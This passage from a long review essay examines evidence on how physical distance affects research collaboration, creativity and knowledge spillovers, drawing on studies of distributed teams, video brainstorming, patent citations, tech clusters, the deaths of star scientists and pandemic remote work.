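They also found that teams rearrange their work to suit where their members are. In three of their field studies, people who tried to work closely with distant colleagues on difficult problems used the technology less and less. One software team split its design into modules and gave each module to a single site. A finance group that had reconciled its figures by product line, across continents, switched to reconciling them by region.

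This could help explain why, in Lin and colleagues' data, scientists were less likely to help conceive the research when their team was distributed. If two sites can't easily shape an idea together, one may shape it alone and send the other a well-defined task. Olson and Olson saw existing teams change in this way, which suggests that distance can cause the change. But those teams were in companies, and academics may still choose distant partners for routine work from the start.

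Whether people are willing to collaborate depends largely on incentives. Olson and Olson spent several years encouraging biomedical researchers to share ideas and data online. Many senior researchers weren't interested, because they feared someone else would use their data to make a discovery and get the credit. Clinicians who needed large numbers of patients for their trials were much more interested.

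Technology readiness means having the right habits as well as the equipment. Olson and Olson advise introducing new tools in small steps, since an organisation that barely uses email is unlikely to adopt screen sharing. They saw groups spend the first 30 minutes of an hour-long video meeting getting everyone connected.

Their most successful scientific case was a group of space physicists who study the upper atmosphere. The physicists had long collaborated, and they did their detailed work alone or with local colleagues. They used a shared online system to watch data arrive from instruments around the world and discuss it. Developers redesigned the system about ten times in seven years as the physicists became more used to it. It also let students and scientists in developing countries join conversations that had been open mainly to people at the instruments.

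### How strong the evidence is, and what has changed

Olson and Olson describe their conclusions as hypotheses that need further testing. Their most striking figures come from six software teams that each worked in a single project room. These teams produced twice the company average per unit of staff time and took a third of the average time to get to market. But they had also learned a new development method and had no other projects, so sharing a room may account for only part of the gain.

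Olson and Olson's laboratory studies give a cleaner comparison. More than 70 groups of three people who already knew each other spent 90 minutes designing an automatic post office. Groups with only an audio link and a shared editor produced worse designs than groups in the same room. Groups that also had video produced designs as good as those made face to face, but spent more time clarifying what they meant and organising the work. The groups were spread over several conditions, so the studies could easily have missed a moderate difference in quality.

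Many of the complaints about equipment in *Distance Matters* are now out of date. Few researchers today would need training to join a video call, for example. *New Fundamentals for CSCW Research* (CSCW stands for computer-supported cooperative work) looks back after 15 years and calls distant collaboration "the new normal" in engineering, research and software development.

*Does Distance Still Matter?* (2014) challenges the claim about coupling as well. It compares four ethnographic studies of global software development, in which researchers observed people at work. It finds that common ground and readiness to collaborate still matter, along with organisational management, which wasn't one of the original four conditions. But it argues that closely coupled tasks encourage remote workers to put in extra effort. If so, dividing a project into independent parts gives people less reason to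 stay in touch, because they rarely need each other.

Both accounts could be right, since tightly coupled work may be harder at a distance and also give people a stronger reason to overcome the difficulty. That extra effort may be less common among academics than among professional software developers, because developers usually have to finish their projects, while two academics with other things to do can let theirs lapse.

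### Misunderstandings that nobody notices

People in a room can point at things, glance at whoever is speaking or overhear that a colleague is stuck. Olson and Olson watched one designer sketch an idea in the air with his hands, and later saw someone refer to it by pointing at the same spot. Even good video leaves out much of this. *Social gaze dynamics in teams* points out that ordinary video systems don't show people what their teammates are looking at.

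Missing context is especially harmful when people don't know that they lack it. Cramton's *The Mutual Knowledge Problem and Its Consequences for Dispersed Collaboration* examines this problem. *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams* (Cummings, 2010) cites her work for the claim that distance leads to more misunderstandings. Mutual knowledge is close to what Olson and Olson call common ground.

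Olson and Olson describe a one-hour video conference between London and Chicago that began 45 minutes late. The people in London could see that their colleagues were missing but didn't know why until someone in Chicago walked in drenched with melting snow. Everyone in Chicago knew about the snowstorm, but telling London would have taken extra effort.

Some gaps in knowledge take longer to discover. Suppose a statistician emails a biologist to ask which samples to leave out of an analysis, and hears nothing for three days. The biologist may be ill, or she may think the file she sent last week already answers the question. If the statistician worked on the same corridor, he would see that her office was dark. Instead he guesses which samples to exclude, and they may not discover that he guessed wrong until the paper is nearly finished.

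*Understanding effects of proximity on collaboration* looks at how being nearby helps people start conversations, establish common ground and stay aware of changes that affect their work. A scheduled video call helps with common ground but does much less for the other two. For example, a remote statistician who could clear up a colleague's problem in a minute may not know the problem exists.

Several companies made early attempts to recreate this awareness with video links that stayed open between offices or let people glance into a colleague's room from their desks. The links made communication easier, but the companies abandoned them after a trial period, partly because the benefits didn't justify the cost. Equipment is far cheaper now, so cost is a weaker objection, though people may still not want a camera on them all day.

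Misunderstandings also make it harder to trust a partner, and trust matters when neither side can see what the other is doing. Olson and Olson cite an experiment by Elena Rocco in which people played an investment game that rewarded cooperation but tempted each player to cheat. Groups that discussed their strategy in person cooperated, while cooperation broke down in groups that used only text chat. Text-chat groups cooperated more if their members had met in person beforehand. A game is very different from a research project, but the result suggests that an early visit could be worth more than the work done during it.

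### Time zones

Misunderstandings take longer to fix when teammates work different hours. Two sites six hours apart share only two hours of an ordinary eight-hour working day, and sites eight or more hours apart share none. Suppose it takes three questions and three answers to settle how to handle an odd result. Two people on the same corridor might finish in an afternoon, but two people whose working days don't overlap will need about three days. A tightly coupled project may produce several such problems a week.

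At a car company with sites in the United States and Europe, Olson and Olson saw tension rise during the hours when both sites were at work, as people rushed to settle things before one side went home. Outside those hours the pace was more relaxed, because nobody could resolve anything until the next day. The shared hours also fell in the morning for the Americans, who were still sleepy, and in the afternoon for the French, who were alert.

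Cultural differences made this worse. The company held a regular video meeting at 7.30 on Friday mornings, US time, so that the French engineers could join in their afternoon. But Friday afternoon fell outside the normal French working week. The French engineers didn't complain to the manager, but gave one-word answers to almost every agenda item. A colleague in the same office would probably have known why they were irritated.

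Time differences can help with loosely coupled work, since one site can pick up a task when another finishes for the day. These handoffs require a clear record of what each site has done, and would suit the six-city pollution survey far better than the new sensor. Olson and Olson did not measure the net effect of time differences. In Lin and colleagues' data, most of the raw gap for papers appears among distributed teams within one time zone, so awkward hours are probably not the main problem.

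### Coordination across universities

In *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, Cummings and Kiesler (2007) studied 491 research projects funded by the US National Science Foundation, looking at outcomes such as new knowledge, new tools and the training of students. Projects that involved more universities tended to have fewer outcomes and to do less to coordinate their work. Dividing up responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators were especially good predictors of success.

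Cummings and Kiesler then used mediation analysis to test whether poor coordination could account for the shortfall. Suppose projects at one university produce ten outcomes on average and projects across four universities produce seven. If the four-university projects that coordinate as well as single-university ones also produce ten, coordination accounts for the whole difference. In the real data, insufficient coordination explained the negative link between the number of universities and project outcomes.

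This is encouraging, because a team can decide to coordinate better. But Cummings and Kiesler did not randomly assign projects to coordinate well or badly, so a project's success could also have improved its coordination. Investigators have more knowledge to pass on when their experiments are working, and they may stop calling each other when a project stalls. An ambitious project might also need more universities and be more likely to fail wherever its members work.

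The number of universities involved is also different from the distance between them. Cummings lists several ways that institutions differ which could make coordination harder, such as counting different journals towards promotion, dividing the year into semesters or quarters, and having their own rules on ethics approval and patents. Two universities on opposite sides of a street would face these problems, while two offices of one organisation could be an ocean apart and avoid most of them. Some of the shortfall that Cummings and Kiesler found may therefore come from crossing institutional boundaries, which a move to the same city would not fix.

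Their outcomes are also a weak measure of breakthroughs. A project that trains students and builds a useful tool does well on this measure even if it doesn't displace any earlier work.

### Inventing ideas over video

Talking through a screen might make people less creative even when their team coordinates well. Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav tested this in *Virtual Communication Curbs Creative Idea Generation* (*Nature*, 2022). They began before the pandemic, after managers said they had trouble innovating with remote workers. According to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, Brucks at first suspected that the trouble came from coordinating large global teams. The experiments gave every pair the same short task, which largely separated the effect of video from problems of coordination.

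In a laboratory experiment, Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav randomly paired 602 people to work either in the same room or over video. Each pair had five minutes to think of creative uses for a Frisbee or bubble wrap, then one minute to choose their best idea. Pairs in the same room came up with 15 to 20 per cent more ideas, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Levav works.

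Brucks and Levav tested a more realistic task in a field experiment with 1,490 engineers at a telecommunications infrastructure company, across sites in five countries in Europe, the Middle East and South Asia. The engineers again worked in random pairs, and each pair proposed new products for the company and chose one to submit, according to Nature Asia. Pairs who met in person produced about one more idea (17 per cent more) than remote pairs, and judges rated their ideas as more creative.

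Brucks and Levav excluded a group of engineers in Poland who met in a hotel conference room and largely ignored the instructions. Medical Xpress (2022) quotes the researchers on the group's "notable preoccupation with the hotel catering's coffee and cookie station". Excluding a whole site because of how people behaved isn't ideal, but the laboratory experiment, which didn't depend on that site, found a similar effect.

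The main strength of this work is that pairs were randomly assigned to meet in person or by video, so selection can't explain why the video pairs had fewer ideas.

### More ideas, but not a better final choice

Video did not make people worse at choosing among their ideas. Scientific American's *Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity* reports that video pairs were better than in-person pairs at picking their best idea in the laboratory, and that the two groups' final ideas did not differ in quality in the field. Brian Uzzi, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told the magazine that choosing well only helps if people have strong options.

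The engineers who met in person had more ideas to choose from, but the ones they submitted were no better. A rough calculation suggests that the extra ideas would have improved the best one only slightly. In-person pairs had one more idea than video pairs, a 17 per cent gain, which means about seven ideas compared with six. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and every pair picks its best one, the best of seven beats the best of six by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on average. An experiment with 745 pairs could easily miss a difference that small. The in-person ideas were also more creative on average, which might have widened the gap, but not enough for it to show in the final choice.

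This fits Olson and Olson's automatic post office task, where groups with video also did as well as those in the same room. In both cases, people worked less smoothly or had fewer ideas over video, but the quality of what they ended up with did not clearly differ.

### Why video might narrow thinking

Brucks and Levav think people come up with fewer ideas on video because of where they look. Levav argues that narrowing people's field of vision also narrows their thinking. In their study, they placed random objects around the rooms and tracked participants' gaze. People on video spent almost twice as long looking at their partner as people meeting in person did, and less time looking around the room. Those who looked around more also tended to come up with more ideas.

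The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that video reduces the number of ideas. Brucks and Levav randomly assigned people to video, but not to look around the room. People often look away while they are thinking, so having ideas might cause the wandering gaze rather than result from it. Some rival explanations look less likely, because HealthDay's *Do zoom meetings kill creativity?* (2022) reports that speech, facial responses and trust were similar in both settings. Participants saw only their partner on the screen. In an ordinary call they would also see themselves, which could distract them further.

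Brucks suggests turning the camera off while generating ideas. Her students told her they felt freer that way, but this is only anecdotal. The advice also seems to conflict with that of Olson and Olson, who recommend video for people with little common ground. A team could follow both by leaving the camera on while people explain the problem and turning it off once they start listing ideas. An experiment that randomly assigned some pairs to switch off their cameras would test both the advice and the explanation behind it.

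The effect might also fade as people get used to video. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, Brucks doubts this because the effect also appeared among engineers doing a more complicated task. But neither experiment followed the same pairs over time. Olson and Olson describe two pairs of researchers who kept audio and video links open between their offices for two to three years. At first the links seemed seriously limited, with problems such as poor eye contact, but the researchers adapted and stopped worrying about them. Two well-motivated pairs are weak evidence, though they had far longer to adapt than anyone in Brucks and Levav's experiments.

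### Experiments with other tools

A direct replication of Brucks and Levav's work would be valuable, but later experiments have mostly tested different tools. Virtual reality is an obvious one to test because it surrounds people with a room they can look around. *Virtual reality, face-to-face, and 2D video conferencing differently impact fatigue, creativity, flow* cites a preliminary study in which people in virtual reality filled more sticky notes with ideas than people on a video call. The researchers who ran that study did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

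*Remote collaboration in virtual reality induces physiological synchrony comparable to face-to-face interaction* measured how strongly people felt they were together with others. The feeling was strongest in person and weakest on video. Virtual reality was in between, but not significantly better than video. People might also feel close to a colleague without having more ideas.

Showing people data about their virtual meeting may make the meeting less productive. In *When Feedback Backfires*, researchers showed members of online groups how long each person had been speaking, hoping to balance the discussion. Groups that saw the display averaged 7 ideas, compared with 12 for groups that didn't. The researchers suggest that the display pressured or distracted people. Distraction would fit Brucks and Levav's account, since the display gave people something else on the screen to watch. But the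 reported statistics imply a sample of only about two dozen groups, so the true effect could be much smaller.

### From a five-minute task to a research project

Brucks and Levav's result is probably a poor guide to how much a remote project loses over several months. The laboratory pairs had five minutes and could not come back to the problem the next day, as researchers can. If a pair on video has one idea fewer than it would have had in person, it can talk for another minute or two, which is much easier than flying to meet. Its members can also think alone between calls or try out ideas on colleagues nearby. And if Weitzman is right that growth depends mainly on developing ideas, having slightly fewer of them may not matter much.

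In other ways the experiments may understate the harm. Both people in each pair understood the task from the start, so they had little chance to misunderstand each other. They didn't have to work out what the problem was, or combine results that depended on each other. It is also harder to keep track of who knows what in a team of six than in a pair. The sensor project could suffer badly from these difficulties even if video had no effect on the number of ideas.

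Poor coordination therefore seems more likely to seriously harm a long project than the narrower attention people have on a call, though the evidence on coordination is less rigorous.

### What a distant team can repair

The practices that Cummings and Kiesler found most important are also among the easiest to adopt. A team can write down who is responsible for each task and set aside time for people to explain what they have learned. It can agree in advance who will get credit for shared data, which might have reassured the biomedical researchers. If its members work in different time zones, they can use their few shared hours to discuss unsettled questions and put progress reports in writing.

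Running online meetings well also helps. Teams at Boeing held successful ones with a facilitator who could fix technical faults and regularly asked the remote sites for their views. Some people who had been driving an hour to attend chose to join from their offices instead. But these meetings worked best for formal presentations and brief progress reports. They were not good for building a team's identity, and had little of the storytelling and side conversation that people enjoyed in person.

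Common ground takes longer to build at a distance. Olson and Olson describe more than 1,000 engineers at four main sites who successfully maintained a telephone company's software. They shared a detailed process, and everyone knew who could change which part of the code. Most had been on the project for many years, and a newcomer needed about two years to learn what the others knew. A research team with a two-year grant doesn't have that long, but its members could build common ground faster by spending time together at the start, when they have the least of it and the most ambiguous decisions to make.

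The problems caused by distance are hardest to fix in tightly coupled work. A team can divide its work differently, but some problems don't split well, and forcing them into separate parts may mean giving up the most original version of the project. The two laboratories could each improve half of an existing sensor without meeting, but to invent a new one they would probably need to share a workshop for a few months, or at least visit often.

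The car company's other solution was to post French and German engineers to the United States for three years, and Americans to Germany. Their colleagues back home could call them to find out who was in charge of something, or why the Americans had behaved oddly in a meeting. The posted engineers also passed on local news that the Americans hadn't realised anyone in France would need.

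## What is learned by being near the leading groups

The engineers the car company posted abroad picked up news that nobody would have thought to send them. People who live near the leading groups in a field may pick up news in the same way, even from people they never work with. The four AI safety researchers in Nairobi can talk to each other, but they don't live near any of the leading groups.

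Economists have good evidence that knowledge travels more easily over short distances, but weaker evidence that people who live near its source do better work as a result.

### Following knowledge through patents

Knowledge spillovers are hard to measure because people don't keep records of what they overhear. *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson, 1992) looked for traces of spillovers in patents, which have to cite the earlier inventions they build on. If inventors learn more from people nearby, they should cite local patents unusually often.

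It isn't obvious how often inventors would cite nearby patents if distance made no difference to what they learned. Silicon Valley inventors might still cite Stanford patents often, simply because many of those patents concern semiconductors and many people who work on semiconductors live in Silicon Valley.

Jaffe and his co-authors therefore paired each citing patent with a control patent from the same technology class and year. They then compared how often the citing patents and the controls came from the same place as the original invention. They examined nearly 9,000 citations to university and company patents from 1975 and 1980. The table shows the results for university patents from 1980, excluding cases where a university cited itself.

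| Same place as the cited patent | Citing patents | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 69.3% | 58.5% |
| State | 10.5% | 4.1% |
| Metropolitan area | 6.9% | 1.1% |

A citing patent was about six times as likely as its control to come from the same metropolitan area as the patent it cited. But 93 per cent of the citing patents came from elsewhere, so most people who built on these inventions didn't live near the inventors.

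The local advantage also seems to fade, so living nearby may mostly help people learn things sooner. Citations to university patents from 1975 came longer after the patent on average, and only 4.3 per cent of them were from the same metropolitan area, against 1.0 per cent of controls.

Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005), in *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*, objected that the controls were too loosely matched. Jaffe and his co-authors matched patents on about 400 broad technology classes, such as "Robots", although the Patent Office had about 100,000 narrower ones. Suppose one Pittsburgh patent for a robotic hand cites another, and the control is a patent for a welding robot from Detroit. The comparison would suggest a local spillover, but perhaps Pittsburgh just has many specialists in robotic hands. When Thompson and Fox-Kean matched on narrower classes, the local effects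 within the United States disappeared, although inventors still favoured patents from their own country.

The original paper contains a hint of the same problem. Jaffe and colleagues calculated how often citations would match by chance, given how concentrated each technology class was. For the 1975 patents, the chance rate was 3.4 per cent at the metropolitan level, about three times the rate among the controls. Against that higher baseline, the local excess was significant for only one of the three groups of patents.

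Very close matching can also remove part of the effect being measured. This happens if, for example, specialists in robotic hands moved to Pittsburgh because they learn from each other there, and the control comes from the same specialism.

Thompson (2006), in *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, avoided having to choose controls by comparing the citations that inventors supply in a patent with those that the government's patent examiner adds. Both kinds concern the same invention, but the examiner has no reason to know more about the inventor's neighbours than about anyone else. Inventors' citations were 25 per cent more likely than examiners' to match the patent's state or metropolitan area. If 8 per cent of examiners' citations were local, for example, 10 per cent of inventors' would be. I find this the most convincing of the patent estimates, and it is far smaller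 than a sixfold difference.

Distance seems to matter even for published science. Belenzon and Schankerman (2010), in *Spreading the Word*, found that citations to university patents fall sharply with distance up to about 100 miles, and that distance also limits the spread of knowledge from scientific publications. The internet has not clearly ended the effect of distance. *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* repeats the matched comparison for patents granted in 1976, 1986, 1996 and 2006, with several ways of choosing controls, and reports that local effects grew after the 1980s.

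### Whether large clusters make inventors more productive

A citation shows that someone used an idea, but they might have had an equally good one without it. To find out whether nearby knowledge improves people's work, economists have studied clusters, cities where many people work in the same field. The ten largest US computer science clusters contain 69 per cent of the country's inventors in that field.

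In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) followed 109,846 inventors and concluded that they produce more and better patents when they move to a larger cluster. The estimated effect is modest. Doubling a cluster's size is associated with about 5 per cent more patents per inventor.

Moretti used two further tests to rule out other explanations for his result. People might move to large clusters just as their careers take off, or a local subsidy might both attract inventors and pay for more patents. Wiebe (2026), in a comment in the same journal, found serious mistakes in both tests. One test tracked inventors before and after they moved, but it didn't use the change in cluster size that the move caused. The other used changes in the number of inventors in other cities to predict local growth, but because of a coding error, the program subtracted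 one city's figures from another's. When Wiebe corrected the mistakes, neither test showed a significant effect.

Clusters may still have an effect. Wiebe notes that the data misclassify some moves, which could hide it. But the main result is now only a correlation. In his post *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe says the funder Coefficient Giving hired him to extend the study because it was the main evidence on technology clusters behind the funder's housing grants.

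Wiebe also disputes the claim that larger clusters produce better patents. In his corrected analysis, doubling a cluster's size is associated with about 5 per cent fewer citations per patent. He suggests that large firms in big cities may file weak patents for use in lawsuits.

I'm less sure of this part of Wiebe's critique. He divides each patent's citations by its number of inventors, so a patent with 10 citations scores 5 if it has two inventors and 2 if it has five. Inventors in larger clusters have more co-inventors, which lowers their scores even if their patents are just as influential. In one version where he in effect leaves out this division, the estimate shrinks by more than half and is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level.

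Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, used tax changes to get around the problem that successful people choose where to live. When one state raises taxes on high earners, some of its top inventors (the most productive 5 per cent over the previous ten years) leave, and the places they move to gain inventors for reasons unrelated to local research. Murata and Nakajima estimate that each extra top inventor raises local patenting by 6 per cent, and by 4 per cent among inventors who had never shared a patent or an employer with the newcomer.

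The result for that second group matters most here, because it suggests that knowledge reaches people with no formal link to its source. But a tax rise also drives out executives and investors, who may bring money and companies to the same destinations. The estimate also can't hold in the largest clusters. One area gained 81 top inventors in a single year, and if each had raised patenting by 6 per cent, the area's other inventors would have filed almost six times as many patents. The estimate may be more accurate for smaller places, where one excellent newcomer changes a lot.

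### Chance meetings in Silicon Valley

None of these studies observed anyone meeting. *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions* (Atkin, Chen and Popov, 2022) came closer by using smartphone location data. It inferred where people in Silicon Valley worked from the buildings where their phones spent the most time, and identified more than 51,000 workers at firms that held or applied for patents. It recorded a meeting when the phones of two workers from different firms were in the same place at the same time.

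Firms whose workers met more often also cited each other's patents more. This could just mean that people arrange to meet those they want to learn from, so Atkin, Chen and Popov looked at meetings between the two firms' neighbours. Suppose a chip design firm in Palo Alto is next door to a furniture maker, and a software firm in San Jose is next door to a medical supplier. If the furniture and medical workers often end up in the same places, that's probably because of where the roads, homes and cafés are. The chip and software workers will tend to run into each other for the same reason, even if they have no other reason to meet. The researchers also ignored meetings within 5 km of either firm, in case firms had chosen their offices to be near particular people.

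They estimate that removing a quarter of meetings would reduce citations between the firms by about 8 per cent, and that having a quarter of office workers stay at home would reduce them by about 5 per cent. *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters* calls this perhaps the most direct evidence of knowledge spillovers, and I think the design is clever. But the phone data can't show whether two people spoke. They also cover only 15 months from September 2016, while the patent data start in 2007, so the method has to assume that people's habits had been fairly stable.

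Atkin and colleagues cite a historical parallel from Michael Andrews, who studied US counties that banned alcohol at different times. After the bars closed, people invented different kinds of things and patenting fell, presumably because drinkers had been exchanging some useful ideas there.

Other evidence suggests that these exchanges depend on very short distances. *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity* studied 251 startups in a shared building that assigned offices at random. Startups were more likely to adopt a web technology if a close neighbour already used it. Those more than 20 metres apart on the same floor influenced each other no more than startups on different floors did. Adopting a neighbour's web tools is very different from making a breakthrough, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the pattern came from startups choosing their neighbours. Moving to the same city as a leading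 group may therefore achieve little for someone who works in a different building.

### Feedback for juniors and its cost to seniors

Newcomers have the most to learn from people nearby. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) studied software engineers at a large US company between 2019 and 2024. The engineers reviewed each other's code online, which left a record of how much feedback each received.

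Before the pandemic, some teams sat together while others were split between two buildings several blocks apart. When the offices closed, everyone worked at a distance, so working conditions changed more for the teams that had sat together. Suppose their members went from 12 comments on each piece of code to 9, while members of split teams went from 10 to 9. The pandemic could explain the drop of 1 that both groups share, but the extra drop of 2 is harder to explain without distance. The company later ordered people back to the office, so the researchers could also study the opposite change.

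Sitting near teammates increased feedback by 18.3 per cent and improved code quality. The gains went mostly to younger engineers and those new to the firm. Experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near teammates, because helping others takes time. A laboratory that brings its students and senior scientists together should therefore expect the senior scientists to finish less of their own work, at least for a while.

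In the 2023 version of the paper, Emanuel and colleagues report that sitting together lowered pay rises in the short run but increased them later. Women both gave and received more of the extra mentoring. A single distant teammate also reduced feedback among the teammates who still shared a building, perhaps because the team moved its discussions online to include everyone.

The study measured effects on teammates, so it can't show what a junior researcher gains from living near a leading group she doesn't belong to. She might get advice over lunch, but a senior engineer at another company has no duty to review her code.

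Emanuel and Harrington (2026) make a broader case in *In Person*, a book due out in October. They argue that working side by side makes people more creative as well as better trained, and call these benefits the "Proximity Effect". According to the publisher's summary, remote work suits crossing tasks off a list but erodes the quality of work. Emanuel and Harrington don't want everyone in the office all week, though. According to the British publisher, they criticise companies for counting attendance when what matters is whether colleagues come in at the same time.

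Emanuel and Harrington's case that working in person helps creativity goes further than their study of engineers, which measured feedback and code. An extract in the Harvard Gazette, *Time to bring remote workers back in?*, relies heavily on the film studio Pixar, where Steve Jobs designed a headquarters with a central atrium so that people would bump into each other. They connect the building to hits such as *Finding Nemo* and *WALL-E*. But Pixar made *Toy Story*, *A Bug's Life* and *Toy Story 2* before it moved in, while its staff were scattered over several office parks, so its history is about equally good evidence that great work doesn't need an atrium.

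### What happened when leading scientists disappeared

If people benefit from having excellent scientists nearby, they should do worse when those scientists suddenly leave. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome academics from German universities. The mathematics department at Göttingen, then perhaps the best in the world, lost more than half its members, while other departments lost nobody.

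In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Fabian Waldinger compared the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained in these departments. Those who had lost many colleagues, or very eminent ones, did not become less productive than those who had lost none, even when he counted only colleagues in the same specialism. However, an earlier version of the paper found that people whose co-authors had been dismissed produced about an eighth less in physics and a sixth less in chemistry.

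This result is strong evidence that established scientists in that period gained little from good colleagues nearby whom they didn't write papers with. Political pressure in Nazi Germany may have affected how much everyone published, but it could hide a real loss only if it affected the damaged departments less than the others, and I can't see why it would.

*Superstar Extinction* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. Their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The loss depended more on how similar a co-author's topics were to those of the scientist who died than on whether the two had worked in the same place.

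These co-authors already knew the star, so they had less need to live nearby to find out what the star was thinking. The study can't show what happened to neighbours who had never collaborated with the star, but its result fits Waldinger's finding that the important relationships are with people who work on the same problem, wherever they live.

### How both sets of results can hold

The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Atkin and colleagues counted citations between firms, and Waldinger counted scientists' publications. Suppose a physicist hears a useful idea from a neighbour at lunch and works on it for a year. If the neighbour had left, she might have spent the year on an idea from a journal and published just as much. In that case, knowledge would flow more easily between neighbours, but losing one would not lower her output.

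Career stage probably matters too. The engineers who gained most from sitting together were young or new to the company, while Waldinger's scientists were mostly established. His earlier paper, *Quality Matters* (2010), found that doctoral students in mathematics had worse careers when their departments lost their best professors. Students learn which problems are worth working on largely from their teachers, and a professor who already knows this may have little to learn from nearby colleagues.

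Clusters of companies also differ from university departments in how closely people's work is related. A physics department may contain one person who studies magnets and another who studies stars, so an excellent colleague may not be able to help. In Silicon Valley, thousands of people work on closely related products, so being near others usually also means being near people with the same problems. Having the same problems is what seemed to matter when star scientists died.

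Secrecy could increase the advantage of being near the leading groups. Academic scientists publish most of what they find, so a distant colleague can read it a few months later. Companies may not publish at all, which leaves conversation and job moves among the few ways their knowledge spreads. If this is right, living near the leading groups should help most when a person is new to the field, works on the same topics as those groups and can't read about their results. I don't know of a study that tests all three conditions together.

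### Whether closeness narrows ideas

Learning from the leading groups may also lead people to copy them. At Jussieu, laboratories that moved into the same building gradually cited more of the same work. If everyone near a leading group reads the same papers and trusts the same methods, people farther away might find it easier to keep different ideas.

Yiling Lin, James Evans and Lingfei Wu (2022) argue in *New directions in science emerge from disconnection and discord* that unusual combinations of earlier work lead to new directions. They found that papers with such combinations were nearly twice as likely to be disruptive as conventional ones, though this could take ten years or more to show in citations. The result is weak evidence for living far away, because it concerns the distance between ideas. Researchers can combine unrelated literatures or stick to a fashionable one whether they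 live in San Francisco or Nairobi. Lin and Wu's *Nature* study with Frey found that distributed teams mix disciplines more often but are still less disruptive. The 2022 result also relies on the disruption index and shares its problems.

In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019), Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans tested whether close communities make more mistakes. They compared published claims about how drugs affect genes with the results of a large automated programme of experiments. They had findings from more than one experiment for 2,493 claims. Claims from communities with many shared authors and similar methods were less likely to replicate than claims from communities with more independent teams.

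This makes sense, because repeating an experiment is most useful when the second team might notice what the first got wrong. Suppose three laboratories all use a chemical from the same contaminated batch. Their papers will agree, but together they provide hardly more evidence than one paper would. A fourth laboratory that buys its chemicals elsewhere could expose the mistake.

I find this more persuasive than the evidence on disruption, because outside experiments tested which claims were right. It is still a correlation from one area of biology. Weak claims might attract a small group of enthusiasts while other scientists ignore them, and the weakness would then have caused the close community. Danchev and his co-authors measured whether laboratories shared authors and methods, and two laboratories on the same street can share neither.

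The best causal evidence comes from another study of scientists who died early, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin found that after a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. This suggests that a dominant group can keep good ideas out of a field, perhaps because newcomers don't want to challenge it or can't get its members to take them seriously.

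But these outsiders were people who hadn't collaborated with the star, and many may have worked in the same cities. Their success also came after the star had gone, so it doesn't show that outsiders do well while a leading group is still dominant. A distant researcher may be free to pursue an unfashionable idea but still need the leading group to review her paper or support her grant.

A direct test of whether distance itself helps would compare groups working on the same topic at different distances from its main centre, and check how often other laboratories could reproduce their results. It would also need to record how much each group talks to researchers at the centre, because a group in Nairobi that joins the leading groups' online seminar every week may think much as they do.

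## What the pandemic showed about remote work and new ideas

When lockdowns began in March 2020, even people who worked next door to a leading group lost the benefits of being near it. Holtz (2021) reports in *The Effects of Remote Work* that about one in three US workers switched to working from home within weeks. This was the largest natural experiment on working apart that economists had ever had, but it is harder to interpret than the one at Jussieu, where some laboratories moved while others stayed.

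### What a lockdown can and can't separate

The main advantage of studying a lockdown is that hardly anyone chose to go home, which largely removes the problem of selection.

When everyone goes home in the same week, there are no office workers to compare them with. Schools also closed, so many parents worked with children in the room. Laboratories closed, and many scientists dropped their own topics to study the virus. Suppose a chemist published four papers in 2019 and two in 2021. She may have missed her colleagues' advice, but she also lost her laboratory for months and spent her mornings teaching her son. We can't tell from her publication record which of these mattered.

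Pandemic studies are also only indirect evidence about distributed teams, whose members normally have colleagues nearby at their own institutions. In 2020 many of them lost in-person contact with those colleagues too. People who had shared a laboratory also stopped meeting in person, but publication databases still recorded them as colocated.

### Contact between groups at Microsoft

Holtz was part of a team, led by Longqi Yang, that studied 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States from December 2019 to June 2020. The team used anonymised records of emails, calendars, messages, calls and working hours. Before the pandemic, 18 per cent of the company's employees had worked from home. The lockdown didn't change where those people worked, so the team attributed any change in their behaviour to other effects of the pandemic. To estimate the effect of remote work, the team subtracted that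 change from the change among people who had just left the office.

*The future of information work*, an article by members of the team, gives the main estimates.

| Outcome | Change due to remote work |
|---|---|
| Number of business groups a person had contact with | −7% |
| Share of collaboration time spent with other business groups | −26% |
| Number of ties bridging separate working groups | −9% |
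| Share of collaboration time spent on bridging ties | −41% |
| Share of collaboration time spent on weak ties | −32% |

People kept most of their distant contacts but spent much less time with them. Someone who had spent two of every 20 hours of collaboration on bridging ties would now spend about 1.2 hours. Employees also added and dropped fewer contacts each month and relied more on email and less on live conversation.

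The method assumes that the rest of the pandemic affected both groups equally, which is doubtful. People who had worked at home for years probably had a proper desk and a routine, while colleagues sent home in March might have had neither. Some of the estimated effect could come from being unprepared. If so, the gap between the groups should have narrowed as people settled in, but Holtz reports that the two groups' contacts moved in parallel after the change. However, the data cover only the first few months, so they wouldn't show a slower recovery.

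### Email on one campus

Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of co-location on human communication networks*, tracked the email of 2,834 faculty members and postdocs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for 18 months from late December 2019. They also knew how far apart people's offices were. They counted two people as having a tie on any day when each emailed the other. A tie was weak if the two had no contacts in common, so that it connected otherwise separate parts of the network.

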